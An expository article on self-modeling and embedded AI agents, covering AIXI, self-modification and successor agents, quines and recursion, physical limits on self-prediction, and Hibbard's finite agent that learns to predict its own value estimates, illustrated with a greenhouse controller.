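# Self-modeling agents in a finite universe: how an agent can represent itself and its successors

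## Agents that are part of the world they act in

A self-modeling agent is a program that chooses its actions using a model of the world that includes a description of the program itself. Theorists of artificial intelligence study such agents because every real program runs on hardware inside the world it acts on. Its memory and time are limited, an accident or a deliberate command can change its code, and it can write other programs to carry on its work. The classical mathematics of rational choice leaves all of this out. Much of the work to account for these facts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and from the school around Marcus Hutter, whose idealised agent AIXI is the usual starting point. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard takes a different approach in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He assumes that the universe holds a finite, though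 very large, amount of information, and concludes that finite mathematics is enough to describe any agent in it.

### The standard picture

In the usual setup, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step, the agent takes one action from a finite set, and the environment returns one observation from another finite set. The history, written h, is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy assigns an action to every history.

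A utility function u(h) scores a history h, here between 0 and 1, by how well it meets the agent's goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that reinforcement learning is a special case, in which each observation includes a numerical reward and the utility of a history is its latest reward. The agent weights utility n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point of utility ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 of a point now.

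The agent rarely knows what its action will lead to, so it compares actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Hibbard's example is a robot that sees a hitman about to shoot a victim and can shoot the hitman first. He scores the outcomes mainly by what happens to the victim. If the robot holds its fire, the hitman stays unhurt, and the victim dies with probability 0.7 (value 0.2), survives with a wound with probability 0.2 (value 0.6) or escapes with probability 0.1 (value 1.0). The expected value of holding fire is therefore 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.36. The robot shoots because shooting has a higher expected value, 0.764. Most of that comes from the outcome in which the hitman dies and the victim is unhurt, which has probability 0.7 and value 0.8.

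For an agent that acts many times over, Hibbard writes the value of a history with two equations:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over actions a of v(ha)

v(ha) = sum over observations o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here ha is the history h followed by action a, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability that the agent's model of the environment assigns to observation o after ha. The first equation adds the present utility to the discounted value of the best next action. The second averages over the possible observations. Applying the two equations alternately produces a tree of all possible futures, much as in chess, and the agent takes the action whose branch has the highest value.

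The tree in these equations does not include whatever computes it. The "max" also assumes that at every later step, a chooser with the same u and the same ρ will again pick the best action. This assumption is harmless for an agent that nothing can alter.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Hutter's AIXI is the limiting case of this picture. It does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computable one, meaning every one that some program could simulate. A program of length ℓ bits gets the starting weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. Observations then shift the weights towards the programs that predicted them, and AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, because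 no other agent collects more expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) remarks, it is close to being AIXI's definition.

No computer can run AIXI, because choosing its actions requires knowing what every possible program would output, and no program can determine in general which ones run forever without producing anything. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI in its usual form is not even "limit computable", meaning that no program can make successive guesses at AIXI's next action that are sure to settle eventually on the right one. Ties are part of the difficulty. If two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but finding out that they tie can be impossible. An agent that accepts any action within a small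 margin of the best avoids this problem. Leike and Hutter combined this change with a revised definition of long-run value to obtain a near-optimal version that is limit computable. Someone running it could stop it at any time and read off an answer, but wouldn't know whether it had run long enough for the answer to be good.

AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so, as Genewein and colleagues note, it cannot consider a world that contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Its actions respond to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They liken it to a video game player who watches the screen, presses the buttons and has no reason to think the game is simulating him.

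Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, discusses an AIXI-like machine that drops an anvil on itself. The machine could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory cells, but it could not consider the possibility that its future behaviour depends on those cells, because no hypothesis in its collection has that form. Punishing it for risky behaviour is an obvious remedy, but Bensinger argues that punishment is too late once the anvil has landed. A defender of AIXI can fairly reply that any learner, humans included, may fail to learn that a thing is fatal before trying it. But a person can at least form the thought that a blow to the head would end their thinking, and can act on it without a trial.

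### Embedded agents

An embedded agent is a physical part of its environment. Demski and Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, explain the idea by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold in his head every game he might be playing, while Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of agents like Emmy: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of parts similar to those of everything else. These features are connected; for instance, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, but an anvil could break those parts.

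"Embedded Agency" objects to AIXI because Emmy faces difficulties of a different kind from Alexei's, which a faster computer would not remove. Impracticality alone would not be an objection, since theorists study plenty of models that nobody would ever run. Alexei is unsure only which game he is playing. Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate description of her world, and even if she knew its exact laws and starting state, she could not work out most of what follows from them. The literature calls this inability to work out the consequences logical or computational uncertainty, which means uncertainty about what a computation will output or what follows from known facts.

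Choice also becomes harder to define. To compare actions, an agent considers what would happen after each one. Suppose Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the left-hand path. The probability of a good outcome given that she goes right is then the probability of "right and good" divided by the probability of "right", which is 0/0 and therefore undefined. Demski and Garrabrant count reasoning about actions an agent will not take among the field's open problems.

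Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the difference in size between an agent and its world in *The World Is Bigger!*. They define a class of environments that can simulate any program and in which each small region changes according to its immediate neighbourhood. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells where a cell and its eight neighbours determine that cell's next colour. An agent in such a world is a pattern within a finite patch of the grid. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can enlarge an agent until it has more capacity than its environment, but this is impossible in the grid because the agent always occupies a finite part of an infinite world.

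They also prove that as long as the rest of the grid affects the agent's internal state only through its inputs, the agent's interaction with the world amounts to a policy acting on a partially observed environment. The standard concepts of "history" and "policy" therefore still apply to an embedded agent while this boundary holds. A falling anvil or a hardware fault breaks the boundary because it changes the agent's internal state without passing through its inputs.

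One response is to give the agent beliefs about itself as well as its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) does this with hypotheses about "universes", each of which includes both the agent's own policy and its environment. The agent then predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it can be as uncertain about its actions as about its observations. Unlike AIXI, it has a self-model, which is the part of an agent's model of the world that describes its own computation or behaviour.

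### Changing oneself and building a successor

Self-modification is an action that changes the agent's own program, policy or goals. Everitt and colleagues add it to the standard agent model by giving each action two parts, one that affects the world and one that names the policy the agent will use at the next step. To stay unchanged, an agent names its current policy. The names might be program texts. There are always more policies than names, so some policies have no name. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, and its behaviour changes as a result.

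Self-modification includes accidents as well as deliberate reprogramming. A robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code modifies itself, and so does a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Ordinary learning does not count. An agent that acts differently on Tuesday because of what it observed on Monday is still following the same policy, because a policy gives an action for every history.

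The model also shows why self-modification can be treated as a case of building a successor, a later agent that an agent either becomes or constructs. The agent values a change by which program will choose actions afterwards and what state the world will be in. Whether that program runs on the old machine or a new one matters only if it affects those facts. In Demski and Garrabrant's account, an embedded agent's future self is one more part of its environment, and building a successor that shares its goals is not deeply different from keeping its own goals over time. The two differ in practice, because an agent that builds a separate machine may still be around to switch it off, whereas one that overwrites itself has removed the program that could have reversed the decision.

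Some changes look safe, such as the rewrites Everitt and colleagues mention that save computing time while leaving the agent's behaviour essentially the same. But the agent has to know that its behaviour will stay the same, and the most valuable upgrades are those that improve its behaviour.

### A controller and its replacement

A small controller heats a greenhouse. Every minute it reads a thermometer and sets a valve. Its utility function gives 1 for each minute the temperature stays within a set range and 0 for every other minute. The processor is slow, and the controller keeps the temperature in range for 90 minutes out of 100. Its storage also holds a second program, which is much faster and uses a method the controller does not know. A single command would replace the current program with the second one.

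Suppose the new program would keep the range in 99 minutes out of 100 if it works as hoped, and never if it is faulty or pursues some other goal. Let p be the probability that it works. Installing it is worth an average of 0.99p per minute, compared with 0.90 for keeping the current program, so the controller should install it if p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Discounting doesn't change this threshold because it scales both values equally.

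The arithmetic is easy, but finding p is hard. The controller cannot use the tree of futures to find it. To fill in the branch that begins with "install", it would have to trace what the new program does minute by minute, and the new program is attractive because it does computations that the old one has no time for. The controller also cannot rely on the "max" in Hibbard's equation, because after the installation a different program chooses, possibly by a different utility function. It could test the new program on a few recorded days and estimate p from the results, or look for a proof that the program keeps the temperature in range.

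Proof in this sense belongs to a formal theory, which consists of a precise language, starting statements (the axioms) and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a simple program can check it line by line. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition. For example, a theory whose only axiom is "there is a largest number" is consistent but not sound, because the axiom is false of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The standard theory of those numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication, and induction, the principle that whatever holds of 0 and carries over from each number to the next holds of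 them all. Because programs and proofs are finite strings that can be encoded as numbers, PA can express claims about what a program will do and even about what PA itself can prove. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, limits how far a theory can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

The controller's decision therefore depends on three questions. How much can it represent about itself when that representation has to share a small memory with everything else? What would justify trusting the replacement if the controller cannot trace what the replacement would do? Will the new program still have the old one's goals once it controls the valve?

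## Whether an agent can hold a complete description of itself

Three things could count as the greenhouse controller's description of itself: its program text, a record of its full current state, and a prediction of its next action. The program text is the list of instructions it runs, which stays the same unless something rewrites it. The full state is the content of every memory cell at one instant, including the latest temperature reading and the controller's current place in the program. A program can contain its whole text, but no machine is guaranteed to fit a record of its whole state into part of its memory. Exact self-prediction is impossible for some agents and too slow to be useful for many others.

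### Program text

Even storing the text looks impossible at first. A program that prints its own text seems to need a copy of that text inside it, the copy seems to need a further copy inside it, and so on without end. Yet these two lines of Python, a widely used programming language, print themselves exactly:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks the one gap, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. In the second line, `s % s` fills the gap with the template's own text, in quotation marks. Python therefore prints `s = ` followed by the quoted template, which is the first line of the program. After the line break it prints `print(s % s)`, which is the second line.

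There is no regress because the stored text is a copy of the program with a piece missing, and the program produces that piece by quoting text it already has. Python does not process the quoted text again, so the gap inside the quotation stays unfilled.

An agent has little use for printing its own text, but the logician Stephen Kleene proved something much stronger, his second recursion theorem. Give every program a number, and write run(n, x) for the output of program n on input x. For any computable function g of two inputs, there is a program n* such that, for every x,

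run(n*, x) = g(n*, x)

So if some procedure takes a program text as one of its inputs, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, derives a quine from the recursion theorem. In the form Svozil uses, the theorem guarantees that for any computable rule f that turns programs into programs, some program n₀ behaves exactly like f(n₀). Let f be the computable rule r, where r(y) is the program that ignores its input and prints the fixed value y. Then n₀ behaves like r(n₀), which prints n₀. If r(y) instead computes g(y, x) from its input x, the same step yields the general equation above.

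A small change to the quine shows what the theorem adds:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

This program rebuilds its own text and measures it instead of printing it. It outputs 50, the number of characters in the program, counting the line break. In the same way, the controller's program could search its own text for a faulty instruction, compare the text line by line with that of the proposed replacement, or look for a proof about what the program will do when run.

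One objection is that a quine copies only its code. Its output leaves out the contents of memory and of the registers (the few cells a processor works on directly), as well as the Python interpreter that determines what the two lines do. If an engineer restarted the greenhouse controller from its code alone, it would begin at the first instruction with no record of last month's temperatures.

The usual reply is that the program text, the starting contents of memory and a log of all inputs determine every later state of a deterministic machine. An agent that stores all three has a complete description of itself in compressed form, and it can rebuild any past state by rerunning the program from the start. The interpreter is also a program, so the description can include its text. Svozil even concludes that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory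 of itself, though he adds that such a theory does not make the system omniscient and that finding it is a different problem.

The reply works for questions about what the program would do on given inputs, which matter most when the controller compares itself with a replacement. It does not give the controller its present state. The log grows with every reading, and rerunning the program takes time and uses working memory, so the controller's state keeps changing during the rerun.

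### The full current state

If an agent consists of 3 bits of a 5-bit world, it has 2^3 = 8 possible states and the world has 2^5 = 32. Each state of the agent is compatible with four states of the world, because the other two bits can be in any of four states. The agent cannot tell those four worlds apart, since its beliefs are part of its own state and that state is the same in all of them. In general, an agent consisting of M bits of an N-bit world cannot distinguish between the 2^(N−M) world states compatible with each of its own states.

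The same counting argument applies to a record that an agent keeps of itself. Suppose the controller has M bits of memory and uses k < M of them for a file meant to describe its full state. The file can have only 2^k different contents, but the controller can be in 2^M states, so some states must share the same file. If the controller used its entire memory as the file, the record would just be the state itself, and no memory would be left for reading it.

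Compression helps if the state is orderly. A memory full of zeros, for example, has a very short description. But fewer than one in 1,024 of all M-bit states can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the state itself, because there are too few short descriptions. Real memories are far from random, so a compressed self-record may fit most of the time, though no compression method can work for every state.

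Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a related limit for physical measurement: no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) describes a measurement in this setting as a mapping from the states of the measured system to the internal states of the observer. When the observer is part of the system, each state of the whole has a "restriction" to the observer, which is what remains of that state if one ignores everything else. Two states of the whole with the same restriction look identical to the observer, and in any nontrivial case at least one such pair exists. For classical systems, this is because the observer has fewer independent quantities than the whole.

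Breuer's theorem assumes only that whatever the observer learns is reflected in its own state, and that this state does not fully determine the state of the whole. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or by chance. Classical positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, so the limit does not come from having a finite number of bits. A better instrument does not remove the limit, because adding it to the observer makes the observer larger but still only part of the whole.

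Breuer's theorem applies only to distinguishing all present states. The observer may still be able to distinguish a great many states, and the theorem does not rule out an accurate record of a past state or a measurement of the observer by someone else. But *Undecidable classical properties of observers* points out that a second observer who checks the first faces the same problem about their own state. If the greenhouse had a second controller to monitor the first, the two together would still lack a complete record of themselves as a pair.

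Inspecting a system also usually changes it, as Svozil points out. He pictures two coupled pendulums, a very heavy one as the object and a very light one as the measuring device. In classical physics, the disturbance to the heavy pendulum can be as small as one likes, but in quantum mechanics it has a minimum because the two must exchange at least one quantum. A digital controller has a cruder version of this problem. To record the contents of a register, it must write to memory, which changes the memory's state.

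### Predicting one's own next action

Suppose the controller has a routine that forecasts whether a program will open or close the valve. The routine takes the program's text and the current temperature reading, always finishes, and returns either "open" or "close". By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that runs this routine on its own text and then does the opposite of the forecast, so the forecast about this program is always wrong.

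The argument applies to any routine, however fast or clever, as long as the routine finishes before the program acts and the program uses the result. A routine that tried to forecast by simulating the program would never finish, because each simulated program would call the routine on the same text, and the routine would have to simulate that call as well.

Prediction can still succeed when the prediction affects the outcome. If a controller always takes the predicted action, every forecast comes true. Forecasts can also be correct if the controller ignores them, because making one doesn't change what it does. Prediction fails when no forecast leads to the action it predicts, as with a program that has two actions and always takes the one that wasn't forecast. An agent may also use an approximate model of its own behaviour, learned from experience, and theorists have built idealised predictors,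 called reflective oracles, that avoid the contradiction by answering at random in some cases.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turned the contrary case into a theorem about every device that observes, predicts or remembers. Let U be the set of all complete courses of events that the laws of physics allow. Wolpert describes a device by two functions on U:

- X(u), the setup, covers how someone has configured the device in the course of events u, including which question it is to answer.
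- Y(u), the conclusion, is +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", and each answer occurs somewhere in U.

The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup x such that its conclusion Y(u) correctly answers "does Γ have the value γ?" in every course of events u with that setup. The device cannot infer −Y, the opposite of its own conclusion. If the question is whether −Y is +1, the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the device concludes "no". No setup can make the device correct, because that would require Y = −Y, which is false for both +1 and −1.

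Wolpert applies this to a clockwork universe. At noon, a computer predicts whether the universe's state that evening will lie outside a set H, displaying +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". H contains every evening state that the laws of physics produce from a possible noon state in which the display is +1. If the computer displays +1, the evening's state therefore lies inside H. If it displays −1, the state lies outside H, because classical laws never merge two different states into one. The prediction is wrong either way, even if the computer has a thousand years to prepare or its program already includes the correct answer. Wolpert concludes that the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in this limited sense, to claim that sufficient knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future.

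The theorem assumes that the device is part of the universe it makes inferences about, and that it succeeds only if its answers are guaranteed to be correct in every course of events compatible with the setup. It does not rely on chaos, quantum mechanics or a limit on computing power. The standard for success is so demanding that no device can infer even its own conclusion, because one of the questions it would have to answer correctly is "is the conclusion −1?"

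Wolpert says that these limits often do not matter in practice. For any single quantity, some possible device can infer it, so a question that one device cannot answer may be easy for another. His argument does not rule out the greenhouse controller predicting whether tomorrow will be cold, unless the weather depends on its forecast in a perverse way. The argument is more likely to apply when the controller reasons about its own choices, because the same machine produces both the forecast and the choice. Wolpert also rejects an older claim that no prediction of a person's future can account for the effect of that person learning the prediction. Engineers routinely handle such effects with adaptive control and with Bellman's equations, a family that includes Hibbard's two equations for the value of a history.

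### The time that self-prediction takes

Even an agent that never acts against its forecasts needs time to make them. *Physical unknowables* cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who discussed this problem in 1950 using the example of Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel. Shandy can publish two volumes of his life a year, but they cover far less time than he needs to write them.

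Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a computer cannot finish an exact simulation of its universe, itself included, by the moment being simulated. Suppose it could do this for a moment Δt steps from now, stopping when it has the answer and keeping the answer in memory. At Δt, its memory would contain a description of both the environment and the memory's own contents. But if the environment has more than one possible state, that description is longer than the memory's contents, so the memory could not contain it.

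Predicting one action can take much less work than computing the whole state of the universe. If the controller's program contains a rule that closes the valve whenever the temperature passes 30 degrees, the controller can read the rule and know what it will do on a hot day without simulating anything. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on the program, and no method finds one for every program. The best-known obstacle is the halting problem, which came up earlier with AIXI. No program can tell in general which programs eventually stop.

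That result assumes no limit on the memory a program can use. If a machine has a fixed memory of N bits, we can find out whether it will ever stop by running it for 2^N steps. Here N counts everything in the machine that can change, including its registers and its place in the program, and we assume the machine is deterministic and receives no input while it runs. It has 2^N possible states, so if it is still running after 2^N steps, it has been in some state at least twice. Because it is deterministic, it will keep repeating the steps between those two visits and never stop.

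The check works, but it can take an extremely long time. A machine that uses its N bits of memory to count upwards and stops at the largest number takes nearly 2^N steps, and the check can't finish until the machine stops. That is about a thousand steps for 10 bits and about 10^2466 steps for one kilobyte (8,192 bits).

The checker also needs more memory than the machine it checks, because it must hold an N-bit running copy of the machine and a counter of roughly N bits that goes up to 2^N. Another method runs two copies, one at double speed, and waits for their states to match, but this also takes about 2N bits. No checker could work within the machine's own N bits and leave a little room to spare, because a program could then use the spare room to run the check on itself and do the opposite, running forever if the result was "stops" and stopping if it was "runs forever". An observer with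 a larger machine can therefore decide whether a finite-memory machine halts, but the smaller machine has no general way to decide this about itself.

### How much the universe can store and compute

The capacity of the universe limits how much larger the checking machine could be. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe can have performed about 10^120 elementary operations since the big bang. It can hold about 10^90 bits in matter and energy, or about 10^120 bits if gravity can also store information.

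The number of operations comes from a theorem of quantum mechanics, due to Margolus and Levitin, by which a system with energy E can go through at most 2E/πħ distinct changes of state per second. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^(−34) joule-seconds. To get the total energy, Lloyd multiplied the average density of the universe, ρ, by the square of the speed of light, c, and by a volume of roughly (ct)³, where t is the universe's age. This is approximately the region from which light has had time to reach us. Multiplying the rate by the age gives

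operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ

A density of about 10^(−27) kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10^10 years give a result close to 10^120. Lloyd ignores small numerical factors throughout, so only the exponent is meaningful.

He estimated the number of bits from entropy, which measures how many different microscopic states a system can be in. Matter would reach its greatest entropy if all of it turned into radiation. This radiation could register a number of bits roughly equal to the number of operations raised to the power 3/4. For 10^120 operations, that is 10^90 bits. Registering that many would require every degree of freedom of every particle.

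The larger estimate relies on the holographic principle, the idea that the information a region can hold is proportional to the area of its boundary, not its volume. Lloyd divided the area of the horizon, about (ct)², by the square of the Planck length, the scale at which quantum effects and gravity are equally important. This again gives about 10^120. He warns that a reliable figure for gravity will not be possible until there is a full quantum theory of gravity.

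By these numbers, decidability is little help in practice. 2^400 is larger than 10^120, so a machine with only 400 bits, or 50 bytes, could run for more steps than the universe can have performed so far. Lloyd's estimates cover only the observable region up to the present, and both totals grow as the universe ages. They do not prove that the universe as a whole is finite, which Hibbard's approach assumes.

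### Could a universe simulate itself?

Lloyd also reads his figures as a lower bound on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe accurately. Wolpert's 2024 paper proves a "self-simulation lemma", by which a universe can contain a computer that computes the future state of that entire universe, including the computer. This seems to conflict with Lloyd's bound, because a computer inside the universe has only part of the universe's bits. The journal version, *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), concludes that we might be living in a simulation that we ourselves are running.

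Wolpert splits a universe into a computer and its environment. Time moves in steps, and a deterministic, computable rule gives the universe's state after any number of steps. The environment has finitely many states. The computer can run any program, and its memory is finite but can always grow. Under these conditions, for every time Δt there is a program that reads the environment's starting state, runs for a finite time and stops with a description of the whole universe as it was at Δt.

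A computer can simulate itself without an infinite regress, in which it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on. By Kleene's theorem, the program can refer to its own text and so reconstruct the computer's starting state without storing endless nested copies. The delay keeps the work finite, because the computer has to simulate only what it had done by Δt, when its own simulation was still unfinished. Wolpert compares the worry about regress to an old argument that no physical system could copy itself without destroying itself. John von Neumann refuted that argument by designing a pattern on a grid of cells that builds a copy of itself and survives. Wolpert considers von Neumann's proof essentially the same as Kleene's.

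One of Wolpert's examples shows how little a self-simulation can involve. The computer stores the environment's starting state and then only counts steps until Δt, when its memory holds just Δt, the starting state and the counter. It keeps these as a description of its own state at Δt, adds a note of its internal settings, and uses a second copy of the starting state to calculate the environment's state at Δt. It now has a full description of the universe at Δt. He concedes that this is a mild form of cheating. In a more ambitious version, the computer calculates continuously, starting on the next moment as soon as it finishes the last, and each round adds another description to its memory.

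A finite universe still satisfies the assumption of a computable rule, because a finite table could list what follows each state. But it violates the assumption that memory can always grow, so it also violates the assumption that the computer can run any program. The more ambitious version must eventually run out of memory. Even the version that only counts fails once Δt is too large to write down, so the lemma cannot hold for every Δt. By the counting argument, the computer also cannot describe every possible state of the universe, however long it takes.

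Wolpert asks what is logically possible and does not assume that our universe meets his conditions. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025) addresses the physical question and argues, from the link between information and energy, that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation.

The counting example could still work in a finite universe if Δt were small enough and the computer had plenty of blank memory. The computer would need room for two full descriptions of its environment at once, so unless those descriptions compress well, its memory must be larger than its environment. The greenhouse controller's memory, by contrast, is tiny compared to the greenhouse and could not hold even one complete description of the air, plants and pipes.

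## Learning a model of one's own value estimates

A greenhouse controller can record how well things went after each past action, even if it is too small to describe its greenhouse and too slow to trace what a faster program would do. *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014) defines an agent that relies on such a record. The agent learns to predict its own value estimates much as it learns to predict the weather, and chooses an upgrade if it predicts that higher values will follow.

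### The finite agent

Hibbard begins with an agent that chooses its actions using the standard equations for v(h) and v(ha). To keep the tree of futures finite, he runs time from step 0 to a large final step T and gives every history that goes past T the value 0.

The probabilities in the tree come from a program that the agent has learned. The candidates are simulations of the environment, written in an ordinary programming language with some restrictions, which Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, spells out. Arrays have a fixed size, no function may call itself, and every loop starts with a fixed number of repetitions. The programs can also draw truly random numbers. Every such program stops, so the halting problem does not arise. From all of them the agent picks

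λ(h) = the program q with the highest P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h when it receives the actions in h, and |q| is the length of q in bits. AIXI gives weight to every program that fits the history, whereas this agent keeps only the highest-scoring one.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent has seen the observations 1, 0, 1, and a candidate program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 whatever the agent does. The probability it assigns to this history, P(h | q), is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability assigns it 0.5³ = 0.125. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so the second program ranks higher if it is at least one bit shorter. Fit matters more as the history grows. If four observations in five are 1s, the first program catches up after about 36 observations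 even if it is ten bits longer.

### Why the tree cannot value an upgrade

This agent is computable, but the computation needed to find λ(h) grows exponentially with the length of the history, and evaluating the tree of futures also takes a lot of computation. Any real agent has to approximate both. A faster processor would improve the approximations and so raise the agent's utility, so a good agent should be able to recognize the benefit of getting one.

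The tree cannot show this because the agent would have to compute with its present resources what it would compute with greater ones, and, as Hibbard remarks, the environment keeps changing in the meantime. The same problem stops the greenhouse controller. If its replacement does a thousand times as much computing per minute, the old controller needs nearly 17 hours to trace one minute of the replacement's computation.

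In chapter 8 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard points out that the equations cannot represent an action that gives the agent a more accurate ρ or a larger set of possible actions. More time would not fix this. Every branch of the tree assumes that the agent chooses in the same way, so the branch that begins with "install" contains no better decisions than the branch that begins with "keep", and the upgrade seems to be worth nothing. If installing it requires a minute of downtime, it seems to be a loss. For the same reason, the tree fails to account for damage to the agent.

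### Predicting values instead of computing them

Hibbard's revised agent looks back instead of forward. At the current step t, it gives each past action an "observed value", calculated from the utilities that followed. In the notation of the 2015 paper, the observed value of the action at step i is

ov_t(i) = [u(h_i) + γ·u(h_(i+1)) + … + γ^(t−i)·u(h_t)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

The numerator is the discounted sum of the utilities from step i up to now. The division scales this sum up to what it would be if the same average continued forever. For example, a constant utility c over n steps has the discounted sum c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). Dividing by 1 − γⁿ gives c/(1 − γ), the value of receiving c forever. The agent then rounds the result to the nearest number in a finite set R.

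Next, the agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations. Each o_i becomes a pair, (o_i, ov_t(i)), and the expanded history is called h′. The agent chooses a model of h′ by the same rule as before:

λ(h′) = the program q with the highest P(h′ | q) · 2^(−|q|)

The winning program has to account for the values as well as the observations, so it includes some procedure for computing them. It is a single model of the environment and of the agent's own evaluations. To choose its next action, the agent uses this model to predict the observed value that each candidate a would get:

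v(ha) = sum over r in R of ρ(observed value of a is r | h′a) · r

This is an ordinary expected value, and the agent takes the action for which it is highest.

An upgrade can now affect the agent's value estimates, because the recorded utilities are those the agent obtained with whatever program was choosing its actions at the time. Suppose the controller gained memory last spring and made better decisions from then on. The later utilities are higher, and so is the observed value of the action that added the memory. The controller did not have to simulate any of those decisions. Hibbard stresses that the agent looks only as far ahead as its next action and so assumes nothing about its future form.

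This self-model describes much less than the program text or the full state, so it fits in a small memory. Hibbard argues that an agent can model its own calculations without circularity because, with a limited history and limited resources, it learns only an approximate model of itself.

### A worked example

Take γ = 0.5 and an agent that has acted three times and received utilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.

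| Action | Discounted sum so far | Divisor | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 | about 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | about 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.6 |

With this discount, a utility of 1 at every step forever is worth 2. The third value, 1.6, rests on a single observation and is what the agent would get if it received 0.8 at every step forever. If the fourth utility is 0, the value of the third action drops to 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07; if it is 1, the value rises to about 1.73. Unlike ordinary observations, which stay fixed, these values change with every step, so the agent has to fit its model to a revised history each time.

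The rule for choosing a model gives an entry based on one utility the same weight as an entry based on thousands. Over a long history, this may do little harm to the agent's estimates of familiar actions, because most entries are old, but it matters more for a recent upgrade, whose effects appear only in the newest entries. Suppose the greenhouse controller discounts by 0.999 per minute, and an upgrade stops the valve for ten minutes, during which utility is 0, then raises the average utility per minute from 0.90 to 0.99. The upgrade increases total discounted utility in the long run. For almost two hours, however, its observed value stays below that of carrying on as before, so an agent that reconsidered after one hour would find evidence for undoing it.

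*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an agent called AIQI that predicts its own return, meaning its discounted reward over the next H steps, without a model of the environment. AIQI avoids unfinished sums by learning only from completed returns. Since a return takes H steps to complete, AIQI inserts returns into its history at intervals of N steps, where N is at least H, and runs a separate predictor for each of the N possible starting points.

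Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the best possible value. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their conditions give H = 66 and N = 104, so each predictor receives one new return every 104 steps. The proof also assumes that the predictors' hypotheses include the true pattern of returns under AIQI's own behaviour, which depends on the predictors. Hibbard's agent reacts sooner, but he offers no comparable proof for it.

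### Utilities that depend on the model

So far the utility function could be any fixed rule for scoring histories. Hibbard prefers one that applies a procedure to the agent's learned model of the environment. A controller that scores raw thermometer readings could do well by warming the thermometer instead of the plants, and designers think about plants and air rather than strings of readings. However, this choice creates a circular dependency, because the observed values depend on the utilities, the utilities depend on the model, and the agent chooses the model partly by how well it predicts the observed values.

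Hibbard breaks the circle by computing utilities from the model of an earlier time step. At step 100, say, the agent could score its history with the model it already has from step 99, and then use the scores to find a new model. However, errors in the old model carry over into the utilities, and Hibbard says that such an approximate utility function could cause behaviour that the agent's designers did not intend.

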